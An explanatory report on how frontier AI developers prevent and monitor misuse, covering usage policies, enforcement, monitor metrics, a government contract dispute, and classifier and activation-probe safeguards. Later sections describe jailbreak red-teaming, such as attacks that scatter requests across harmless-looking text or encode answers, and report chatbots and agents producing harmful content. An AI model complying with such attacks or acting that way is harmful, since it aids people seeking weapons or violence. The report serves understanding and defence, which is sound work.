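# Preventing and monitoring misuse of frontier AI models: usage policies, detection, privacy and regulation

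## Where a developer can stop misuse

Companies that build the most capable AI models prohibit certain harmful uses. To enforce this, they train the models to refuse some requests, screen what users type and what the models answer, keep records of conversations, close accounts, and occasionally report a user to the authorities. The phrase "preventing and monitoring model misuse" for this work comes from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of nine safety processes published on 27 October, a few days before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit. Many leading companies had committed to six of the nine that July, and the government later added the one on misuse.

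The list has six practices under that heading. Developers should find out how people misuse models, including competitors' models. They should filter prompts and answers, train and instruct the model against harmful output, and restrict users who behave suspiciously. They should also be ready to withdraw a model in an emergency, and keep checking whether the safeguards work and whether they limit users' privacy and use of the model too much. The list was not binding (its drafters called it a "potential menu"), but companies responded to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its enforcement team in *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, a page that has the same title as the government's heading.

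### What counts as misuse

The UK government defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier when better ones appear, even though it remains just as capable of harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training.

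*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. If a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice about a dose, that is an accident. If an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) deletes a company's files against its instructions, the fault lies in the model. A person who directs the same agent to break into a stranger's network is misusing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from mistakes and from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, because they need different remedies. Ordinary engineering practices such as testing can prevent many mistakes because nobody is trying to cause them, whereas people who misuse a model do so deliberately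 and adapt to the defences they meet.

"Harmful" is a value judgement, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that this makes misuse a contentious political concept. In practice, each developer decides what counts as harmful for its own products by writing rules, so misuse here means deliberate harmful use that breaks those rules.

Six kinds of harm recur. One is cyberattacks, in which models find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review from February, cites a case in which an attacker automated 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion. It found no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but this part of the review soon became dated. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described attackers' use of the company's models as having moved "from assistant to orchestrator". The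 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

Biological and chemical weapons are the rarest harm and potentially the worst. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one model that outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice build a weapon. It is uncertain how much such knowledge raises the real risk. A novice still needs equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill, and researchers who directly test whether a model helps novices build weapons may break the law.

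Fraud and influence campaigns both rely on imitation. Listeners in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and executives have sent millions to impostors. The evidence on political influence is more mixed. In experiments, models persuade people at least as well as non-experts do, but developers who investigated actual campaigns found little sign that many people shared the material. Sexual images of real people cause harm even when everybody knows they are fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made such an image of them.

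Planned violence differs from other kinds of misuse. Someone who means to attack a neighbour may get no useful help from the model, and the conversation matters mainly as a warning. The closest advice in the UK list is that developers should decide in advance when they will tell the authorities about a user who may be attempting serious harm.

Nobody has good figures for how much misuse there is. Victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it, and incident databases collect what journalists happen to find. Developers' reports are selective too. Anthropic's September cases involved suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and ordinary criminals. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse, so they show what misusers can do but very little about how many there are.

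### The path of a request

Anderljung and Hazell point out that the wording of a request can reveal little about the user's intent. In their example, a criminal or a security professional looking for weak points could ask a model for the most effective ways to hack a certain network.

A developer can first act against misuse during **training**, before anyone uses the model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and it can train the model to decline certain requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, both methods have limits. The biology that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps people design vaccines, so thorough filtering would make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the underlying dangerous capability, so a cleverly worded request may still elicit it. *Building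 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls training the first line of defence but not yet a sufficient one, and notes that separate monitors on prompts and answers are now standard for frontier models.

The developer's next chance to stop misuse is at **account creation**, when a user signs up for its own app or for its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. The developer can turn away fraudulent sign-ups, check identities, and reserve riskier capabilities for users it has vetted. The UK government suggested making these checks stricter where the danger is greater, as with very heavy use or models with fewer safeguards.

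The user then sends **the prompt** to the servers where the model runs, usually together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. A classifier, a model that scores text as harmful or harmless, can check the prompt when it arrives. Refusal is one option at this point. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder one, in which the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

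**The answer** gives the developer another chance to stop misuse, with more information to judge by. The question about the network was ambiguous, but a reply with general advice on securing routers is plainly harmless, while one with working attack code is not. A classifier that checks the output can stop the reply before the user has received all of it.

After an exchange ends, a developer can still look for misuse in **the stored log**. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misusers spread their tasks over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor that judges each exchange and then discards it will miss them. For this reason, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days since June 2026, including those of most business customers who had previously arranged for it to store nothing,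 according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

If the log shows a pattern of misuse, the developer can act on **the account**. It can warn the user, slow the account down, apply stricter filters to it or close it. The UK list adds that users should be able to learn why they lost access, and to appeal. The account holder is not always responsible, since some of the misuse Anthropic found used credentials stolen from its business customers.

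The last point at which a developer can act against misuse is when it **reports the misuse to outsiders**, who may be the police, other developers or the general public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives a practical reason for sharing. Misusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and at least one influence operator used several companies' models at different stages of the work. Each company then has only part of the operation in its logs.

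All of this assumes that the developer runs the model and deals with the user directly. When a cloud company runs the model, the cloud company has the logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that the developers whose models it offers through its Bedrock service cannot see customers' prompts. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores and reviews suspicious traffic itself. When another business builds an app on the API, the developer may be unable to tell that app's users apart. Anthropic, for example, lets the business decide whether to pass on user IDs. When users run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer's only remaining safeguard is the model's training, which users can often undo.

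### Four measures of a monitor

Once a user sends a prompt, the developer depends on monitors, meaning any systems that check how a model is used and flag suspected misuse. Four quantities describe how well a monitor works, and they are easy to confuse.

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising recall usually raises the false-positive rate too, because a monitor that reacts to weaker signs of harm catches more misusers and more innocent people. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, which depends on the users rather than the monitor. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

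Precision depends on the other three, and people tend to misjudge it. A monitor that wrongly flags very few harmless conversations can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are even rarer. Precision is the most important measure for the person who has to read the flagged conversations or decide whether to close an account.

Recall is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody knows how much misuse went undetected. The UK government suggested simulated attacks and random audits of the logs, both of which give partial answers. It also suggested estimating false-positive rates by sampling what the filters had blocked. Such a sample gives precision, but to calculate the false-positive rate, a developer also needs to know the total amount of harmless traffic.

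### The price in harmless use

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some harmless use, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In the first stage of their "Misuse Chain", a person obtains the capability to do harm. In the second, the misuse causes harm, for example when a fake image spreads on social media. In the third, others respond, for instance by prosecuting the person responsible. Anderljung and Hazell claim that interventions earlier in the chain tend to prevent more harmless use along with the misuse.

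Someone who intervenes late can be more precise because they can consider what the user produced and did with it. A developer deciding what to leave out of the training data knows neither, and the decision affects every user. Prompt filters used to be crude in the same way. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for example, turned down a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Today's classifiers are better, but they still have to assess a question about hacking without knowing who is asking.

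Anderljung and Hazell also put the tradeoff as a formula, the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (recall ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on the misuses it catches ÷ average effect on the uses it catches)

(The paper's text inverts the second ratio at one point, but its equation and argument use the form given here.) If the product is above one, the intervention prevents more harm than it destroys in value. The formula accounts for both the base rate and precision, because the ratio of misuses to uses, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, gives the odds that a flagged case is misuse. When misuse is rare, an intervention that looks accurate can therefore destroy more value than the harm it prevents, unless each misuse is very harmful. However,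 the formula counts only lost use. It leaves out privacy and financial cost, though the paper names both as further drawbacks.

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of the argument, gives an example of a blunt tool, a rule that a language model may produce no text related to violence. The rule would block some dangerous material, but it would also stop the model from discussing or writing any novel with a murder in it. The alternative is to leave the subject open, look for users who repeatedly produce unacceptable material, and restrict their accounts. If the monitor is reliable, most people never notice it.

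Under their own scheme, though, training, filters and account bans all belong to the first stage of the chain, because each controls who has which capability. A developer can seldom act at a later stage, but it can choose how many people a measure affects. Banning one account affects far fewer people than banning a subject.

The drawback of acting against individual offenders is that a developer who waits for a pattern has already answered the first few requests. This hardly matters for spam, but it might for weapons. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that for a sufficiently powerful model, even a single case, such as a user building a bioweapon, could be catastrophic. Anderljung and Hazell accept blunt restrictions under much the same conditions, when the possible harm is very large and later measures would not contain it. They suggest an approval process for researchers whom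 such restrictions would sometimes block, such as a chemist with a legitimate question about toxins.

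## What usage policies forbid and how they become working rules

A usage policy binds people because it is part of a contract. Anyone who opens a Claude account accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the usage policy. A company that buys from OpenAI accepts OpenAI's usage rules through its *Business Terms*. Breaking the policy is a breach of contract even when it isn't a crime, and the developer can respond as other suppliers do, by limiting or ending the service.

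The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024.

### Shared bans and differences

All three companies forbid the sexual abuse of children, help for terrorists, intimate images of people who have not consented, encouragement of self-harm, fraud, and malicious hacking. They disagree about some other subjects and differ in how much they spell out. Anthropic sets out its absolute bans under fifteen headings, several with long lists of examples, while Google has four headings and relies on broad phrases such as "illegal activities".

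| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about consenting adults | Bans it | Has no general ban | Bans pornography |
| Political campaigning | Bans deceptive methods | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading claims meant to deceive |
| Conventional weapons | Bans design, production and testing | Bans development, procurement and use | Does not name them, but bans violence and illegal activity |
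| Police work | Bans use in decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence, and most surveillance | Requires its approval | Bans tracking people without consent |
| Exceptions | Some government contracts; vetted security and life-science users | Approved partners, case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value, or large public benefit |

Read plainly, the policies let a campaign manager write an honest leaflet with Claude or Gemini but not with ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply, because a monitor can recognise campaign material more easily than deception, but it also blocks more harmless work.

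OpenAI and Google also handle exceptions differently. OpenAI approves a particular partner for a particular use, so the partner knows in advance what is allowed. Google says only that it may make exceptions when the benefits outweigh the harm, so a novelist or a historian might qualify but can't be sure beforehand.

Since 12 November, Anthropic has banned users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a rule that protects the models rather than the public or the company. It appears in a list that otherwise covers topics such as suicide, eating disorders and harassment. The words "sustained and needless" suggest that a single angry outburst would not break the rule, but the policy does not define them.

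### Uses allowed under conditions

Developers attach conditions to some uses that are risky but too valuable to forbid. When a business uses Claude to advise someone on a medical, legal or financial matter, or to decide on a person's loan, job or benefits, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before it reaches or affects that individual. The business must also say that it used AI. It needs the review to tell a tenant how to answer an eviction notice, but not to explain what a law says in general. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review for certain decisions that go wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a reduced payment still needs review.

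Separate conditions apply to machines. If Claude controls a vehicle or a factory press without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it. The equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force.

OpenAI likewise requires human review when someone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, insurance and migration. Google's narrower condition covers automated decisions that would materially harm a person's rights.

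These rules extend well beyond misuse. A landlord who lets a model rank applicants and never checks the ranking breaks Anthropic's policy, even without intending harm. A count of policy violations can therefore include careless customers as well as malicious ones.

### Duties on businesses

When a business builds an app on a model, the model's developer often cannot see who is using the app, so it makes the business responsible for much of the enforcement. Anthropic's policy covers both the business and the app's end users. It requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface, and it holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT solely responsible for keeping them within the rules. Google also monitors the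 businesses. Its *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of traffic through the Gemini API, with manual checks on projects that look consistently suspicious.

OpenAI used to rely more on approving apps in advance. In February 2021, the earliest date in its policy's changelog, it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. By November 2022 it had stopped requiring developers to register their applications and was using automated and manual monitoring instead. Monitoring suits a service with many customers, but it finds violations only after they have begun.

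The latest version of OpenAI's usage policies requires advance approval for customers in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An ordinary app with a model inside it needs no such approval. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the national security rules as existing principles that the company has now written into the policy.

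The companies also keep considerable discretion. OpenAI may withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Anthropic may act on suspicion of a violation alone, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, warns that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. OpenAI and Google both offer appeals in these policy pages.

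### Rules that protect the company

Parts of every policy protect the developer's business. Anthropic, for example, bans the use of stolen payment cards and unauthorised resale. The most contested of these rules concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A rival can use it to copy some of a model's abilities at much lower cost.

Anthropic forbids training AI models on its outputs without permission. An early version of Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* more broadly banned using the services to develop machine learning models. OpenAI's new text is the most detailed, and forbids customers to use its models to write training data for a competing model, grade that model's answers, or select its training examples. The ban also covers customers who only supply the material to someone else who trains the model. Everyone may still use OpenAI's models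 for research, software development and benchmarking within those limits.

OpenAI gives a safety reason for this ban: a model trained on its outputs may acquire dangerous abilities without acquiring the safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but it does not explain the ban's scope, which follows competition more closely than danger. The ban covers models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It therefore applies to a competitor with excellent safeguards, but may not apply to someone who trains a narrow, dangerous model that does not compete with OpenAI's, though other rules might.

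Other rules, such as bans on jailbreaking, protect both the public from what the safeguards block and the company from embarrassment. OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing," and this ban could deter outsiders from finding faults that the public would want found.

### From a sentence to a decision

No model or reviewer can apply a sentence of policy exactly as written. Suppose a security researcher finds that a popular program crashes when it opens a certain kind of file. The researcher asks Claude whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and asks for code to demonstrate it.

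Anthropic forbids users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities in systems or applications without the system owner's authorisation. It exempts lawful research on systems the user owns or operates, research the owner has authorised, and research within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Answering the researcher under this policy takes several steps. Developers can arrange them differently, but they are roughly as follows.

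When a researcher tests another company's program on their own laptop, somebody has to decide who counts as the "owner". If owning the system is enough, the researcher may test a private copy freely. If the program's author must consent, the same test is a violation. The exemption covers systems that the user owns or operates, which favours the first reading.

Authorisation is harder to handle because it depends on facts outside the conversation, which Claude usually cannot check. The working definition therefore needs signs that a model or a reviewer can see. These might include whether the target is a live system belonging to someone else, whether the user names a bug bounty programme, and whether the request goes further than proving that the flaw exists.

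The developer then sorts example cases. It allows explaining the crash, judging how serious it is and writing a fix, and forbids attacking a named company's server without permission. The demonstration code falls in between, because a software maker may not take the report seriously without it, and a criminal could use it as the starting point for an attack. One possible compromise is to let anyone have code that merely crashes the program, but to give only vetted users code that takes over a machine. Pairs of cases that differ in a single respect are especially useful, such as the same request about the researcher's own computer and about a stranger's.

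**Training data.** The sorted cases can train both the model and the classifiers. To train the model, the developer pairs each request with a good response. For the researcher's request, that response might explain the flaw, offer a repair and ask whose system the researcher is testing. To train a classifier, the developer labels each text, and the classifier learns to produce a score. If almost every training text about exploits is labelled "harmful", the classifier will learn to flag the topic itself, and so will flag the researcher too. The developer therefore needs plenty of harmless examples that look alarming. It must also choose the score at which the system acts, and therefore how many researchers it is willing to stop by mistake.

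**Instructions for reviewers.** Some flagged conversations go to a human reviewer, who may see earlier messages or other activity on the account. Reviewers need instructions on what counts as evidence and how to respond to it. They should take no action against a researcher who has named a real bounty programme and stayed within its scope. If the same account contains a list of strangers' servers, they should pass the case on for investigation. When there is no evidence either way, they should leave the account alone and mention Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

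Anthropic states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Its filters can be stricter than its rules, so the researcher may fail to get the code without having done anything wrong. A reviewer who treated every block as a violation would punish people who had broken no rule.

Cases that reviewers disagree on then go back to the people who wrote the definition. Sometimes the policy itself has to change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) lists user feedback and the company's enforcement priorities among the reasons for a revision that addressed cybersecurity and AI agents.

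Other companies' policies would require a different analysis of the same researcher. OpenAI forbids "malicious or abusive cyber activity", so its reviewers have to judge intent more than permission. Google forbids content that facilitates malware but may make an exception for scientific purposes.

### Similar rules, different behaviour

Similar rules can produce very different chatbots because so much happens between the policy and the product. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, Canadian researchers put the same request to four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026. Gemini supplied harmful content, and Claude refused every version of the request. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between.

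The audit's technical brief covers 420 attempts, in English and French, to draw out harmful material over several messages. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy reports that 145 of them (35%) fully succeeded. The researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so the figure does not measure what an ordinary user would encounter, but it does show that a written ban gives limited assurance about how the product behaves.

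Rules against violence are a good test of this because few rules are less controversial. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which most of the chatbots gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe an earlier failure, in which a reporter documented ChatGPT giving detailed instructions for murder and self-mutilation in July 2025, although OpenAI had said it did not permit the chatbot to generate violent content. They conclude that OpenAI did not appear to put users' rights and welfare first. One reporter's conversations are weak evidence of a company's priorities, but they do show that the rule had failed.

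### A customer that refused the terms

In all the cases so far, the developer is assumed to be the stronger party. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, showed what can happen when the developer is not.

Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor restrictions for government customers. It had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two contractual prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused.

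On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). The government normally uses this designation against foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, 2026), but the ban on contractors threatened its business well beyond that contract.

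The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company, provisionally in March and then in a full ruling in August. Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. This counts against the government's claim, though the Pentagon could have wanted Anthropic's product and still distrusted the company.

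The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing tasks the department considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had made a similar case against the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

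The argument has some force, because a developer that runs its own model can alter it, watch it and switch it off. These powers also let the developer enforce a usage policy. A customer that cannot tolerate them can buy from someone else, and nobody in the dispute denied that the department could do so. Semafor noted that even the first California ruling left the department free to find other contractors. The disagreement is about whether the government may also penalise a company for insisting on its terms.

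Anthropic says it may not, at least on this evidence. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

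Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but they applied only to Claude and could not stop the department from pursuing the same uses with another company's model. OpenAI's November policy partly overlaps with them. It requires human judgement over the use of force and includes prohibitions concerning mass domestic surveillance.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

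## Blocking harmful requests and answers as they happen

Most customers cannot negotiate a developer's rules the way the Pentagon tried to. They encounter the rules when a chatbot declines a request or stops partway through an answer. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate classifier running alongside the model may block the prompt or cut off the answer.

### Training a model to refuse

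Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it first on pairs of requests and good responses, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other models grade them, and training favours the kinds of answer that scored well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists both methods as common among frontier developers, but describes their reliability as an open question.

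Early refusal training taught models either to help fully or to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (safety report) explains why this worked badly when a user's intent was unclear. Many questions in biology or computer security have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model that can only answer or refuse will either withhold the general explanation from a student or give the details to somebody who words the question innocently. OpenAI therefore switched to "safe completions", in which the model helps as much as the safety policy allows.

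Refusals have since become more dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers tests of the model with its outer safeguards switched off. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of prompts about severe biological misuse, up from 94.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

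The remaining 8.5% comes from tests of deliberate jailbreak attacks, so it doesn't measure how often Astra answers ordinary hacking requests. But attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still comply with them when it acts as an agent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of zero for plainly harmful chat requests and 1 to 2% when users added a jailbreak. The rate was 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use tools to carry out harmful tasks.

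### Why developers added classifiers

In refusal training, a developer trains one model both to help users and to guard against them. A jailbreak exploits this by making a forbidden request look like one the model should help with. A classifier has a simpler job because it only has to produce a score, and its developer can train it solely to tell harmful text from harmless text. The developer can also retrain it within weeks without changing the main model.

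A second layer is most useful when it fails on different attacks from the first. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate classifier each miss one attack in a hundred. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in ten thousand gets past both. But if the same trick defeats both, the classifier adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

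The drawback is that a classifier has to process everybody's traffic. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that these problems had limited the system's use, and described how Anthropic redesigned it. Their classifiers are meant only to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

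### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. A developer has few real examples of people asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, so it uses language models to write synthetic prompts and answers, each labeled as allowed or blocked. It then trains a small language model to predict the labels.

For most of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose a blocking threshold that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. With the refusal rate fixed, researchers can compare designs by how many attacks each one stops.

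Written rules make the classifier easier to correct. When Anthropic wanted its Claude Fable 5 model to block fewer harmless biology questions, it first rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

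A classifier trained this way can only be as good as its examples, and synthetic conversations differ from real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding data that looks more like production traffic, as well as synthetic examples of borderline cases.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

The 2025 system had one classifier that checked only prompts and another that checked only answers. Attackers exploited this separation by spreading a request through harmless-looking material, so that the prompt classifier had nothing obvious to detect, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt.

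Such attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The drop did not much reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two attacks suggested to them that adversaries could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

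They replaced the prompt classifier with an **exchange classifier**, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words), using the whole conversation each time. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put it together, and a coded answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions that produced the code. This test used the exchange classifier alone, without a separate classifier for answers.

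Anthropic compared the designs by paying outsiders to attack them, a practice known as red-teaming. Participants received eight forbidden questions about weapons and looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. An attack was classed as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

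The old design had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to check the answers.

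### Sending suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on everything wastes most of the computation. Anthropic's next design was a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that decides whether to block them. Because the small classifier blocks nothing itself, it can flag many harmless exchanges without causing refusals.

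In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one, needed about a third of the compute, and passed about 10% of traffic on to the large classifier. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 units for the initial check plus 0.1 × 1 for the second, or an average of 0.43. The initial check therefore accounts for about 77% of the compute, even though it uses the smaller model.

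The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from updating and optimising the large classifier, which used three times less compute on its own, rather than from the cascade. The system's resistance to attack stayed about the same, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and no attack from the bounty programme worked on all eight questions.

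According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore gives a better idea of what fairly skilled people can do in a limited time than of what a well-funded group could achieve.

### Reading the model's activations

The initial check used most of the computation, so the next step was to make that check require almost no extra computation. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These already contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes the activations as input, so it does not have to process the conversation again.

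At each token the probe calculates

- pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here t is the position of the token in the exchange, and ψₜ is the list of activations at that position from all the model's layers, joined end to end. W is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns in training. To compute Wᵀψₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It then adds b, a single learned number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts this total into a number between 0 and 1. The result, pₜ, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text up to position t.

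A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. To stop such a spike from counting as harm, the authors average the raw scores during training:

- z̄ₜ = (1 ÷ M) × Σₖ (Wᵀψₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

M is the number of tokens in the window, here 16. The index k counts backwards from the current token, Σₖ adds up the scores in the window, and z̄ₜ is their average. The probe then applies σ to z̄ₜ instead of to a single token's score. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which updates a running score with each new token and stores only one number.

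Training raises another difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, since half of the examples that start this way carry the label "harmful". The authors avoid this by giving each position a weight in the training error:

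- wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ ÷ τ)

In this formula, wₜ is the weight for position t, exp is the exponential function, and s runs over all the positions in the exchange. The constant τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A position with an average score of 4 gets almost 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score without penalty if it gives a high one when the harm appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm can stop the rest of the answer.

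Probes need very little computation. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the large one. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a disadvantage in a system meant to leave scientists alone. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than either alone. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe uses the model's activations and the large classifier uses the text.

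### How the production system performed

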